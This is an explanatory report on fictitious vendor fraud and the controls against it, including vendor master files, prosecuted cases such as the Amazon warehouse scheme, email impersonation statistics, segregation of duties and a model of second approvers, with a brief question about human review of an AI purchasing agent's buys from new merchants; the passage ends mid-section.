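# Fictitious vendor fraud, new-vendor controls, and review of an AI agent's purchases from new merchants

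## How does a company decide whom to pay?

Fictitious vendor fraud is the theft of a company's money through payments to a vendor, or supplier, that does not exist or that imitates a real one. The department and process that pay vendors are called accounts payable. A false vendor goes through the same steps as a real one, and the company itself sends the money, usually on an ordinary payment day along with payments for genuine bills.

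Public bodies publish their purchasing procedures more often than companies do, so most documented examples come from cities, universities and government auditors. Businesses use much the same documents.

### From request to payment

Suppose an office needs twenty chairs. The employee who wants them fills in a requisition, an internal request that describes the goods, and a manager approves it. The requisition then goes to a buyer in the purchasing department, who chooses a vendor by comparing prices or inviting bids.

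Before a company can pay a vendor it has never bought from, someone has to create a record for that vendor. *Vendor Master File Review* (2025), an internal audit by the City of Madison, Wisconsin, describes one way to divide this work. The department that wants the purchase collects the vendor's details and documents. Procurement staff check them against city policy, search for an existing record of the same business, and enter the new vendor in the accounting system.

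The buyer next sends the vendor a purchase order, which fixes the items, quantities and prices. The University of South Carolina's *Procure-to-Pay Business Cycle (Purchases Requiring a PO)*, a flowchart for staff, uses a $10,000 threshold to determine whether a second approver must review the order before it is sent. When the chairs arrive, someone counts and inspects them and records the delivery in a receiving report. The vendor sends its invoice, and accounts payable compares the quantities and prices on the purchase order, the receiving report and the invoice. This is the three-way match, which the Washington State Auditor's Office's *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021) treats as standard practice in the field. If the invoice bills for twenty chairs and only eighteen arrived, the match fails, and the company should not pay until someone corrects the invoice or explains the difference.

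Approval usually has two layers. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the audit agency of the US Congress, describes both. An official in the unit that ordered or received the goods confirms that they arrived and met the specification. A second, designated officer then authorizes the payment after making sure that it is lawful, the earlier approvals exist and the amounts are correct. In the federal government, that officer can be personally liable for a wrong payment. The money is sent by check or electronic transfer only after this authorization.

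Several people have handled the purchase by now. At UA Little Rock, a university in Arkansas, the person who wants the goods submits the requisition and later records the receipt. Approvers sign off on the requisition, and central finance departments find the supplier, issue the order, match the receipt and invoice to it, and pay. Duties are split this way deliberately. The University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual*, for example, forbids any one employee to issue the order, do the matching, and authorize the payment.

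Small purchases often skip most of this process. The first question in CSUDH's *Purchase Process* (2015), a flowchart from a California State University campus, is whether the employee can use a purchasing card. If so, the purchase needs no requisition, purchase order or match. The company pays the card issuer, so it doesn't need a vendor record for the shop. Any checking happens afterwards, when someone compares the card statement with the receipts.

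Even on the full route, the person who authorizes a payment rarely examines everything behind it. GAO found it virtually impossible for authorizing officers to review every invoice, given the volume and the pressure to pay promptly. For invoices below a limit, then $2,500, federal agencies could examine a random sample and pay the rest without examining them. Authorizing officers therefore rely on the systems and on colleagues' earlier decisions, including the decision to add the vendor to the list.

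### The vendor master file

A company's vendor master file lists every vendor it can pay. Madison's file holds names, addresses, contact details and tax numbers. *Management of Supplier Master Files*, from Western Australia's Office of the Auditor General, also lists the payment method and bank account among the file's contents. Staff use the file twice in an ordinary purchase, first to issue the order and later to pay the invoice.

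Auditors distinguish transaction data, such as a single invoice, from the information in master files that many transactions rely on. ACCA, an accountancy body, calls the second kind standing data in *Auditing in a computer-based environment* and wants separate controls over it for that reason. Adding a vendor record allows the company to pay that party, into that account, for any number of future invoices, while approving a payment covers only one sum. The clerk who handles the tenth invoice does not check again whether the business exists, because the name is already on the list and the software fills in the bank account from the record.

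Joseph Wells, founder of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), described in the Journal of Accountancy in 2002 how lucrative one false vendor record can be. A writer at an advertising agency registered a business name for $35 and opened a bank account under it. An accomplice in the accounting department created a "new vendor" file with false supporting papers. The first invoice was for $4,900, because the agency rarely examined invoices under $5,000 closely, and the accomplice slipped it into a stack of much larger invoices awaiting approval. Once the vendor was on file, the pair could keep billing without adding it again, and they took almost $700,000 over two years.

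The permission also lasts for a long time. In Madison, about half of the active vendors (9,927 of 19,629) had received no payment for more than four years. Another 1,079 were labeled "inactive", but staff could still enter and pay their invoices. Only the 94 records marked "stop" were closed. After the audit, the city changed 8,308 records to "stop".

Richmond, Virginia, had a better rule, which blocks payments to deactivated vendors, but the city applied it badly. The city auditor's *2024-09 Follow-Up* (Ali, 2024) found that 2,183 of 7,465 active vendors had gone at least 18 months without activity, and 459 of those had received nothing in seven and a half years. The purchasing office had just finished a clean-up, but staff had worked from faulty reports, which also led them to deactivate 64 vendors that the city had paid recently. In Western Australia, ten public bodies held 150,386 supplier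 records, and more than half were active records that nobody had used for over two years.

These audits show that a company's list of payable vendors can be far longer than the list of businesses it deals with. A dishonest employee could use any of the surplus entries without creating a new one. None of the audits traced a theft to a dormant record.

### Goods and services

The three-way match is strong because one of its documents comes from someone who saw the delivery. A person who invents an invoice for chairs must also produce a receiving report or explain why the chairs are missing. The match is weaker for services such as advice, advertising and software support, because there are no delivered goods to count.

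Many organisations accept this and drop the third document, the record of receipt. In the CSUDH flowchart, goods go through a three-way review and services through a two-way review, which compares only the order and the invoice. South Carolina requires a record of receipt only for some categories of purchase, though a department can ask for one in a particular case. A two-way match can catch a vendor that bills more than the agreed price, but not one that did no work, because neither document is evidence that work took place. The company then has only the word of whoever approved the invoice, and in a fraud that person may be the thief or may trust the thief.

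*Billing Schemes*, guidance from the Association of Government Accountants (AGA), says that most false billing is for services, because missing work is easier to hide than missing goods. Anthony Bracco, a fraud specialist, made the same point in a conference talk covered in the New York State Society of CPAs' *Where Most Fraud Really Comes From*, saying that someone would expect to find the goods. AGA gives no count, so this is experienced opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits the advertising agency's case well. Those invoices were for "services performed" under a contract number, wording that matched many genuine invoices in the same stack.

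Purchases of goods are safer but still open to fraud. The match tests only whether three documents agree on items, quantities and prices, so an insider who can arrange both an order and a receipt can get a false vendor through it.

### Where false vendors fit among employee frauds

The usual classification of fraud by people against their own employers is the one in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 cases. Its broadest category is asset misappropriation, the theft or misuse of an employer's resources. This category includes thefts of cash, which in turn include fraudulent disbursements, in which the employee gets the employer to pay money out. A billing scheme is a fraudulent disbursement that uses invoices for things that do not exist, for things at inflated prices, or for the employee's own purchases.

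ACFE divides billing schemes into three branches.

- **Shell company.** The employee bills through a business that exists only for the fraud, often little more than a post office box and a bank account. Fictitious vendors belong here. In a variant that Wells calls a pass-through scheme, the shell does deliver something, which it buys elsewhere and resells to the employer at a mark-up.
- **Non-accomplice vendor.** The vendor is real and knows nothing of the fraud. An employee might pay its invoice twice on purpose, ask for the extra money back, and intercept the refund.
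- **Personal purchases.** The employee buys things for private use and has the company pay.

Checking whether a vendor delivers does not catch a pass-through scheme, because the vendor does deliver. The Journal of Accountancy's *Do you really know where the money’s going?* (2017) describes how a kitchen manufacturer's marketing manager set up an online marketing firm with a polished website and his wife as director. The firm used cheap subcontractors to provide the marketing and charged the manufacturer well above the market average. The owner found out only through a chance conversation with a consultant at a dinner.

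Billing schemes appeared in 508 of ACFE's cases, or 21%, making them the most common way of stealing cash. The median loss was $90,000, and the median scheme ran for 14 months before anyone detected it. These figures come from cases that fraud examiners investigated and chose to report, so they don't measure how many vendors on a typical list are false. The 508 cases also cover all three branches of billing schemes, and only some involved shell companies.

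The count excludes two related types of fraud. ACFE classifies a scheme as corruption when an employee and a real vendor agree to inflate invoices and share the proceeds. An outsider who impersonates a vendor without inside help is not committing occupational fraud.

### New vendor, new record, new bank details

Three different events can put an unfamiliar entry in front of an accounts payable clerk, and people easily confuse them.

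When a vendor is new, meaning the company has never paid it, the company has to find out whether the vendor exists and can supply what it will bill for.

A company may also create a second record for a vendor it already pays. The Western Australian auditors tested 1,311 suspected duplicates and confirmed 93. Most arose because staff left the old record active after a supplier changed its name or bank account. A clerk can also create a duplicate by entering "The Smith Company" without finding the existing record for "Smith Co." The usual cost is an invoice paid twice, but an unused duplicate is also another record that can receive payments and that nobody monitors.

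The third event is a change of bank details on an existing record. The company has a genuine history with the vendor, but the next payment will go to a new account. *Protect your vendor master file from fraudsters* (Washington State Auditor's Office, 2023) describes outsiders who steal public money, starting with a simple request to update a vendor's contact or banking details. Governments in the state had reported $6.8 million in vendor-related payment losses since 2021, some of which they later recovered. The office treats vetting new vendors and confirming changes as separate jobs, and for changes it recommends a callback, which is a call to the vendor on a number already on file. Staff often skip that step. At one Western Australian city, auditors tested 52 amendments and found that staff had made 43 of them without confirming them with the supplier, although the auditors found no fraudulent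 transactions.

Employees can redirect payments too. ACFE classifies this as check and payment tampering, not as a billing scheme, because the invoice is genuine and only the destination is false. Sometimes the thief does it without changing the vendor record. The finance manager of a small media company entered her sister's account number in the online banking system in place of a supplier's, then sent those payments for approval to the one director who did not compare them with the invoices. She took about $75,000 over three years, all under the names of suppliers the company knew.

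A check that looks only for unfamiliar names would flag a new vendor, might needlessly flag a duplicate record of an existing one, and would miss a familiar vendor with a new bank account.

AI purchasing agents, which choose a merchant and pay on behalf of a person or company, face a similar decision. One simple safeguard is to pause a purchase for human review whenever the buyer has not paid that merchant before. Companies have long been cheated by vendors they had just added, and the question is how far that experience supports such a rule.

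## How do fake and lookalike vendors get paid?

Some fake vendors get paid because an employee gets them through the company's approval process. Others get paid because an outsider convinces staff that a stranger's bank account belongs to a supplier they know. The employee usually has to invent a reason for the company to owe money, while the outsider can often redirect a payment the company already owes the real supplier.

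### A shell company that supplies nothing

In the simplest insider scheme, an employee or an accomplice sets up a business that exists only to send invoices, as the writer at the advertising agency did. The vendor's file would contain a name, an address, a bank account, and a series of invoices, each with an approval and a matching payment. Accounts payable would normally keep little more than that for a genuine consultant.

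The files would lack the evidence that only real work produces. A real consultant would have left a report, emails about meetings and employees who remembered the visits. Accounts payable rarely collects this evidence for services, so nobody notices that it is missing. For goods, the thief also has to forge a receiving report or find a colleague who will sign one without checking.

Forgery is common. Fraud examiners surveyed for ACFE's 2026 study reported that perpetrators hid their schemes by creating false paper documents in 39% of cases, false electronic documents in 28%, and false transactions in the accounting system in 19%. Only 11% of cases involved no concealment. These figures cover every kind of fraud by employees, so the rates for shell companies could differ, but they are a good reason not to treat a complete vendor file as proof that the vendor is real.

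### A pass-through company

The files of a pass-through company are in better order because the company does deliver goods. Suppose a company owned by an employee buys twenty chairs from a furniture dealer for $100 each and bills the employer $150 each. The receiving clerk counts twenty chairs, the purchase order and the invoice both list a price of $150, and the three-way match succeeds. The employer has overpaid by $1,000 without anyone forging a document.

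To detect the fraud, someone would have to know who owns the vendor and what the goods are worth, and the purchasing file contains neither fact. At the kitchen manufacturer described in the Journal of Accountancy, the marketing manager persuaded the owner to spend about $125,000 on the company's online presence. The owner knew that competitors were spending on this but had no background in it, and he approved an inflated quote from a firm that the manager's wife ran. An auditor would have found a quote that the owner had approved and evidence that the work was finished.

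The finance director eventually looked into the firm and discovered the wife's ownership and the excessive price. Someone who had made the same inquiries before the first order could probably have found both. The loss is harder to establish than in a pure shell scheme because the manufacturer received some marketing and lost only the markup, for which the article gives no figure.

### Misuse of a real vendor's record

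An employee can also steal under the name of a long-standing supplier. The finance manager who sent a media company's payments to her sister's account was using the names of real suppliers, who, unlike a shell company, would complain if their money did not arrive.

She solved this by paying the same invoice twice. The director who did not compare payments with invoices approved the first payment, which went to her sister. A couple of weeks later, when he was out of the office, she resubmitted the invoice with the supplier's correct bank details, and the more careful director approved it. Only she kept the accounts, so she could spread the extra cost over several expense categories.

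The company's files would show one invoice with two payments to different accounts, though the supplier's entry in the vendor file might show nothing wrong. The scheme's weak point was the delay between the two payments. While the employee was at home ill, a supplier rang to complain about an unpaid invoice, and the assistant covering for her looked in the files.

In other cases the vendor takes part in the fraud. The Journal of Accountancy describes a finance director at a chain of opticians who knew the owner of the small law firm the company used. The lawyer inflated the hours he billed, the finance director approved the invoices, and they split the extra money. The vendor, its bank account and much of its work were genuine, and in the payment files the scheme looks like any other inflated bill. After an anonymous message to the chief executive, an investigator traced about $37,500 over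 two years through the director's emails. The email archive went back no further, so the true loss may have been larger.

None of these suppliers was new to the company that paid it, so a check on new vendors would not have run.

### The Amazon warehouse fraud

Kayricka Wortham, an operations manager at an Amazon warehouse in Smyrna, Georgia, used shell vendors to defraud the company on a large scale. She supervised other staff and could approve both new vendors and their invoices. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia, which prosecuted the case, describes her method in *Mastermind of $10 million Amazon fraud scheme sentenced to 16 years* (2023).

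Wortham gave fake vendors' details to subordinates, who knew nothing of the fraud, and asked them to enter these in Amazon's vendor system. She then approved the vendors, which allowed them to submit invoices. She and her accomplices submitted invoices for goods and services that nobody had supplied. Wortham approved the invoices, and Amazon paid the money into bank accounts the group controlled.

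One employee had entered each vendor and another had approved it, but the approver had supplied the details herself, so dividing the work gave no protection.

The group created more vendors using real people's names and Social Security numbers, which two other Amazon employees gave to Wortham. One, a senior human resources assistant, provided the names of relatives and associates. The other, whose job in loss prevention was to protect the company from theft, provided stolen personal information that he had bought. A US vendor record normally includes a tax number, which can be a Social Security number for a sole proprietor, so a record built from this data could have looked like that of a real person in business.

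Wortham also recruited people to pose as the vendors' contacts, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Amazon employees plead guilty to $10 million fraud* (2022). Presumably, someone would then answer if Amazon got in touch. Reaching a person at a vendor would therefore have been little evidence that the vendor was real.

According to *Ex-Amazon contractor gets 16 years in prison in $10M Atlanta fraud* (Manins, 2026), prosecutors said in court that the group created more than 30 fake companies and that its members bought the stolen data of at least 20 people through the dark web. They also said Brittany Hudson, Wortham's partner, used her father's name and her mother's bank account. Hudson already did business with Amazon as the owner of a company that delivered its packages.

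The group claimed $10.6 million and received about $9.4 million. Fox Business' *Atlanta woman who ripped off Amazon for nearly $10M* (2026) reports more than 1,000 false invoices, so the average claim was at most about $10,600 and the average total claimed through each fake company at most about $350,000. Spreading the claims so widely may have made each vendor less conspicuous. Amazon apparently did not pay about $1.2 million of the claims, but prosecutors did not explain in their releases why it didn't or how it discovered the fraud.

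#### When the fraud took place

Wortham worked at the warehouse from about August 2020 to March 2022. *Jury convicts owner of Amazon delivery business for fraud schemes* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia, 2026) dates the fraud from about January to June 2022.

Some press reports confuse the two periods. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Former Atlanta-area Amazon manager sentenced to 16 years for stealing $9.4M*, for example, dates the scheme from August 2020 to March 2022, which would mean losses of about $500,000 a month over 19 months. The scheme actually lasted six months, with losses of nearly $1.6 million a month, so a periodic audit had far less time to catch it.

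The wrong dates also obscure the fact that the scheme continued after Wortham left Amazon in March 2022. The loss-prevention employee had recruited a second operations manager, at Amazon's site in Duluth, Georgia. According to the 2023 release, this manager allegedly approved fake vendors and invoices too, and kept doing so after Wortham left. Amazon may not have known about Wortham's fraud at that point. The 2026 release also mentions a second, unnamed person at Amazon who approved vendors.

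#### The prosecutions

Prosecutors charged Wortham and Hudson in September 2022, and Wortham pleaded guilty that November. While on bond in January 2023, the couple tried to open a hookah lounge with a franchising company. The company checked their backgrounds, found the fraud charges and sensibly asked about them, but it got its answer from the couple themselves. They sent court papers dismissing the charges, on which they had forged the signature of the judge in their own case. Hudson also sent doctored bank statements.

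A judge sentenced Wortham to 16 years in prison in June 2023. She received another year in March 2026 for the forgery. Hudson was the only defendant who did not take a plea deal. A jury convicted her on all 30 counts in March 2026. In August, a judge sentenced her to 16 years and three months and ordered her to repay $9,469,731 to Amazon. Wortham must repay the same sum. The government has taken more than $3 million from bank accounts in Wortham's case, along with a house worth nearly $1 million and several vehicles.

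### The size of insider billing schemes

The Amazon fraud was far from typical. The best-known figures on ordinary cases come from ACFE's 2026 study of 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, including 876 from the United States and Canada. Fraud examiners certified by ACFE described cases they had personally investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

This design has an advantage over an opinion survey because each entry describes a fraud that someone investigated. But the study leaves out undiscovered frauds and those that companies handled quietly, so it can't be used to estimate a company's chance of being defrauded.

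The typical billing scheme in the study cost the employer about $6,400 a month, while the Amazon group took more than 200 times as much. Billing schemes made up 21% of cases and had a median loss of $90,000. Both figures have changed little in a decade. The Journal of Accountancy gives ACFE's 2016 figures as 22.2% and about $100,000.

Losses varied widely around the median. ACFE also published a table based on 262 billing cases, of which a quarter cost the employer $20,000 or less and a quarter cost $371,000 or more. The mean loss was $694,000, nearly eight times the median, even after ACFE capped the most extreme values. A small number of very large frauds therefore account for much of the money.

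Billing schemes also appeared in a larger share of cases at organizations with fewer than 100 employees (28%) than at larger ones (18%). ACFE suggests that such gaps may come from differences in controls or in how easily people can hide a fraud. Small organizations did have fewer of the controls the study covered.

The gap is between shares of reported frauds, so it doesn't mean that 28% of small businesses have suffered a billing scheme, or that their risk is 50% higher. Few small firms employ a fraud examiner, and some may hire one only after a serious loss, which would affect the mix of cases in the study.

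Among the frauds that examiners submitted, billing schemes appeared in 35% of construction cases, 32% of health care cases, and 13% of banking and financial services cases.

ACFE does not report shell companies separately from other billing schemes, so its published figures show only that fewer than 508 cases involved fictitious vendors. Schemes like the one at the media company count as check and payment tampering, which accounted for 243 of the study's cases. That category had a higher median loss, $114,000, but it also includes forged checks unrelated to vendors.

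### A company with the supplier's name

Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, stole far more than the Amazon group, though he didn't work for either of the companies that paid him (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison For Theft*, 2019).

Rimasauskas targeted two US-based internet companies, one a multinational technology company and the other a social media company. Both regularly did multimillion-dollar business with an Asian maker of computer hardware. He registered a company in Latvia with the same name as the hardware maker and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Employees and agents of the two US companies then received emails, seemingly from the hardware maker's staff, with instructions to send the money they owed for real goods to the Latvian company's accounts. Between about 2013 and 2015, the two companies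 sent more than $120 million.

The hardware maker had delivered the goods it billed for and was owed the money, so an employee comparing the order, the record of receipt and the genuine invoice would have found that they agreed. The name on the receiving account also matched the supplier's, so a bank's payee name check might have found nothing wrong.

Rimasauskas also arranged for the banks to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters to explain why such large sums were arriving. The documents carried false signatures of the US companies' executives and false corporate stamps. He then moved the money quickly through accounts in several countries, including Slovakia, Hungary and Hong Kong.

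Prosecutors did not say that either of the two large companies created a new vendor record, so the fraud may not have involved one. Staff may have replaced the bank details on the hardware maker's existing record, added a second record under the same name, or followed the emailed instructions for individual wires without changing the vendor file. Each of these would leave a different trace, and only the second would add an entry to the payment list, under a name the company already knew.

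Lithuanian police arrested Rimasauskas in March 2017. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, and in December 2019 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison. The judge also ordered him to forfeit about $49.7 million and pay about $26.5 million in restitution.

### Taking over a real vendor's email

Most impostors don't need to register a company. Some use an email address that differs from the real vendor's by a letter or two, and others break into the vendor's own mailbox.

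The Association for Financial Professionals runs an annual payments fraud survey of corporate treasury staff, who manage companies' cash and bank accounts. One respondent described a scammer who took over a key vendor's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which staff processed through every normal approval step (AFP, 2026). The scammer also asked for a change of bank account, and someone entered it in the system before the treasury department could confirm it.

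This case combines both kinds of deception, a false debt and a false bank account. But the vendor was real and well known, and the messages came from its actual address, so even a letter-by-letter check of the address would have found nothing wrong. The company's file would show a long-standing vendor, new invoices and a recent change of bank details.

Another respondent's company avoided a loss by luck. A person posing as a client emailed new bank details to the sales and accounts payable teams. Accounts payable called to confirm them but used the phone number in the email, so the call probably went to the fraudster. The system then failed to update the details correctly, so the payment went to the right account. When the fraudster demanded the money again, the company sent a wire, which came back because the fraudster's account could not accept wires. Staff spoke to the real client only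 after the wire was returned.

The company had called a number supplied by the person making the request, so the call was not a proper callback. A reviewer might still have accepted it as a completed check.

### How often outsiders impersonate vendors

Official statistics usually place this fraud within a wider category called business email compromise. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, uses the term for scams that obtain unauthorized transfers by compromising email accounts or other means of communication. These scams target businesses and individuals who work with suppliers or regularly send wire transfers.

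| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |

Losses rose by about 10% in 2025 and complaints by about 16%. The average loss per complaint was about $123,000, close to the median loss in ACFE's billing cases, though an average and a median are not really comparable. Of the crime types the FBI tracks, only investment fraud cost more.

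The $3.05 billion covers losses to vendor impersonation, to people who pose as a company's chief executive, and to criminals who send home buyers false wire instructions. The FBI doesn't publish a separate figure for false vendors. The total includes only losses that victims reported.

Two of the FBI's examples involved the same bank account. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri received instructions to wire more than $1.3 million, supposedly from a title company, which handles the transfer of a property. The FBI had the receiving account frozen and learned that its owner was the victim of a different scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government office in Oregon reported losing more than $6 million to the same account. Because the receiving bank already had a warning about the account, it contacted the city's bank, which recalled the wire.

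The FBI does not say whom the fraudster impersonated in the Oregon case. The account was already under suspicion before the city sent money to it, but the city could not have learned that from its payment history.

Surveys of companies give a better idea of how often staff encounter these attempts. AFP's January 2026 survey received 465 responses, mostly about events in 2025, and found that 74% of organizations had experienced business email compromise. Nacha, which runs the US network for electronic bank payments, gives the previous year's figure as 63% in *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026). More than half of respondents had received emails from lookalike domains, and 39% of organizations had received genuine emails that fraudsters had intercepted.

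According to AFP, the fraudsters mainly impersonate vendors or executives to change payment instructions. The published highlights of the 2026 survey don't give a percentage for vendors alone, but two summaries of the previous edition, on events in 2024, do. AFP's own summary reports that 60% of respondents cited vendor impersonation as a form of business email compromise, a slight increase. Georgia CEO's *Survey* (2025), a news summary, puts "vendor imposter fraud" at 45%, up 11 percentage points. The two figures probably come from different survey questions, since one rose slightly and the other sharply. By either figure, roughly half of the respondents had encountered a false vendor within a year.

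These percentages include every organization that encountered at least one attempt, even if staff spotted the fake email and deleted it, so they don't measure how many payments went to fraudsters. AFP states that about 20 of every 100 attempts succeed, but a survey of organizations' experiences is a weak basis for a success rate because staff may never notice many failed attempts.

Among surveyed organizations that had experienced payments fraud in 2025, 70% named fraudulent email as a source, 33% named manipulated transfer instructions and 26% named invoice fraud. Only 3% named someone inside the organization. Respondents could give more than one answer.

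That last figure may understate insider fraud, because treasury staff can report only the frauds they know about. A fake email often comes to light within days or weeks, when the real supplier asks for its money. With a shell company that supplies nothing, no real supplier is waiting to be paid, and the median billing scheme in ACFE's study ran for 14 months. If an employee created a fictitious vendor in 2025 and it was still billing undetected in January 2026, AFP's survey would not have included it.

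## Why should different people add, approve and pay a vendor?

To steal through a fictitious vendor, an employee has to get the vendor onto the payment list, win approval for its invoices, send the money, and keep anyone from noticing later. An employee who does all of these jobs can steal without having to deceive a colleague. Companies therefore divide the jobs among several people, a practice called segregation of duties. A thief then needs a colleague who either misses the fraud or joins in.

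### Which jobs to keep apart

The current US government standards are in GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the "Green Book", which took effect with fiscal year 2026. GAO tells managers to have different people authorize transactions, process and record them, review them, and handle the related assets, so that no one person controls every key part of a transaction. *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a guide for local governments from the Washington State Auditor's Office, divides the work in almost the same way, into authorization, recording, reconciliation and custody.

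In accounts payable, authorization means approving a vendor, an order or an invoice, and recording means entering it in the accounting system. Custody usually means holding cash or goods, but an employee who can print checks or release bank transfers has the same power over the company's money. Reconciliation means comparing the company's records with the bank statement to confirm that both show the same payments.

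The separations of duties that matter most against fictitious vendor fraud come before reconciliation, between the people who add a vendor, approve its invoices and pay them. Separating custody of money from recording and reconciliation works well against crude theft. An employee who can send money but can't alter the records leaves a payment that the books don't explain, and whoever reconciles the account will ask about it. But the company records a payment to a fictitious vendor as a genuine expense, so the books and the bank statement agree.

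The table lists the main pairs of jobs that the Washington auditors want different people to hold. An asterisk marks the pairs that they "strongly advise" governments never to combine.

| First job | Second job | What one person could do with both |
|---|---|---|
| Processing payments | Adding or changing vendors | Set up a fictitious vendor, or redirect a real vendor's payments to a personal account |
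| Processing payments | Authorizing payments* | Pay an invoice that nobody else has approved |
| Processing payments | Issuing checks or having access to them* | Alter the payee on a check or deposit it personally |
| Processing payments | Serving as the auditing officer, who certifies payments* | Certify and so conceal an unauthorized payment |
| Processing payments | Reconciling the bank account | Make an unauthorized payment and hide it |
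| Purchasing | Adding vendors | "Buy" nonexistent products from a fake business |
| Purchasing | Processing payments | Order from a fictitious vendor and pay it |
| Purchasing | Receiving goods | Order goods, then keep or sell them |

The guide has no asterisk beside processing payments and adding vendors, the pair of jobs that most directly allows fictitious vendor fraud. For offices that have to combine those two jobs, the auditors suggest substitutes, such as having a manager approve every new vendor. The auditors' office has since issued a second edition, which adds more roles to separate and more substitutes, according to its announcement, *Download your copy of the new and improved Segregation of Duties Guide* (2026).

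Reviewing a vendor when it is added costs little compared with the losses the review could prevent. *Know what to look for to prevent disbursement fraud* (2018), from the same office, describes a county public works employee who took $1,786,232 over ten years through two fake vendors. Colleagues could have questioned any of the payments, but the scheme depended on the county accepting just two new vendors.

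Rules differ in how much they separate duties. The State of Arizona (2015) prohibits any one person from having complete access to the payment process, including vendor setup, vendor bank accounts and the entry of payment requests. That wording alone would let one employee have access to two of these. A separate State of Arizona rule (2022) prevents the person who creates a document from approving it.

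Large organizations can also lose this separation of duties unintentionally. If a finance department asks other departments to enter their own invoices, the same few people may order the goods, receive them and approve the payment. In *Larger governments struggle with segregating duties, too*, the Washington auditors suggest leaving some of this work with central accounts payable staff, who took no part in the purchase.

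### What a second approver adds

Suppose a reviewer wrongly passes a false vendor with probability p, and the company adds a second reviewer who is equally fallible. The probability that both pass the vendor is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

where r is the correlation between their errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, r is 0 and only the first term remains. If they always make the same mistakes, r is 1 and the formula reduces to p, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

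The real error rate for vendor approvals is unknown, so this example assumes that each reviewer wrongly approves 5% of false vendors. Of 1,000 false vendors, a single reviewer would pass 50. Two reviewers with unrelated errors would both pass only two or three (0.25%). If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, both would pass about seven. With a correlation of 0.5, both would pass about 26 (2.6%), so the second reviewer would miss more than half of the false vendors that the first one missed, despite missing only one in 20 overall.

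Most of the benefit therefore comes from the reviewers' errors being independent. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of false vendors would together pass 1% if their errors were unrelated, compared with 2.6% for two reviewers who each miss 5% but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Reviewers in the same company can make the same mistake for many reasons. They may look at the same forged documents or trust the same manager, and the second reviewer can usually see that the first has already approved. The extreme case is one person approving twice, which would make the file appear to show two reviews. Arizona bans this by allowing each approver of an accounts payable transaction to apply only one level of approval.

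The formula also assumes that the company requires both approvals. If either reviewer can approve alone, a thief can try one and then the other. With p = 5% and unrelated errors, the chance that at least one of them approves is 9.75%, almost double the risk with a single reviewer. The finance manager at the media company did something similar when she sent her false payments to the less careful of two directors.

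The formula also assumes that both reviewers are honest. A reviewer who created the false vendor will always approve it, so the company is left with the other reviewer's 5% error rate. Requiring two approvals is still worthwhile in that case, because with only one required, the thief could approve the vendor alone.

### Why the division of work failed at Amazon

At Amazon's warehouse in Georgia, the employees who entered the fake vendors reported to Kayricka Wortham, who approved the vendors. An auditor who checked only that different people had created and approved each vendor would have found no violation. But the employees had little reason to question the details their boss gave them, and anyone with doubts would have had to raise them with the person behind the fraud.

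If an honest person in another department had had to approve the invoices instead of Wortham, that person might have asked what the vendors had supplied. The invoices were false, so the approver would have needed to contact someone who should have seen the goods or the work.

Amazon could have given vendor approval to staff outside the warehouse, so that Wortham had no authority over them. This would have made the fraud harder, though the group's use of real identities and stand-in contacts could still have deceived an outside approver. Requiring two managers to approve each vendor might not have stopped the group, since it recruited a second manager.

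### Collusion and override

GAO acknowledges that segregation of duties cannot prevent all fraud, because two or more employees can collude. In ACFE's 2026 study, 49% of cases involved at least two perpetrators.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around more controls. That is plausible, but the figures cover all kinds of employee fraud, and the number of people may not be the cause. A scheme with access to more money may attract more participants, and a larger group has to share the proceeds. The figures also don't count frauds that never happened because an employee could not find an accomplice or did not dare to approach one. Preventing these frauds is a major reason to divide duties.

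An experiment on bribery gives limited support for the idea that involving more people discourages wrongdoing. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the "four-eyes principle", under which two people take part in a decision, to the side offering the bribe. Involving a second person had no effect when participants played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The repeated game is closer to vendor fraud, which usually involves repeated payments, but a laboratory game about bribery is still a distant comparison.

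Override is a different failure, in which someone with authority sets aside or bypasses a control. ACFE's respondents named override as the main weakness in 19% of cases, compared with 33% for a lack of controls and 18% for a lack of management review. Override's share was about a fifth whether the perpetrator was an ordinary employee, a manager or an owner.

An employee may be able to get past a two-person rule without formal authority. New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, in *Fraud and corruption risks in poor supplier management*, describes a trust whose banking system required one person to raise a payment and another to approve it. Over 15 months, the employee in charge of its finances raised 43 payments to himself, totalling NZ$1.2 million, and approved them with a former employee's login. The banking system could detect that two accounts had been used, but not that one person was using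 both. The trust could have prevented this by closing the former employee's account. GAO wants managers to review access rights regularly for similar reasons.

An employee can also avoid a second approver by keeping invoices below the amount he can approve alone. In a second New Zealand case, an employee and his wife set up several companies to supply his employer and kept their invoices just under his limit. They took NZ$2.2 million. The Serious Fraud Office recommends that more than one person approve every new supplier and every change of bank details, regardless of the amount.

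### How carefully second reviewers look

The best evidence on second reviewers comes from outside accounts payable, mainly from industrial inspection and medicine. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, ran two experiments in which people searched images for rare targets, a task modeled on reading mammograms. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with the second person in each pair working after the first.

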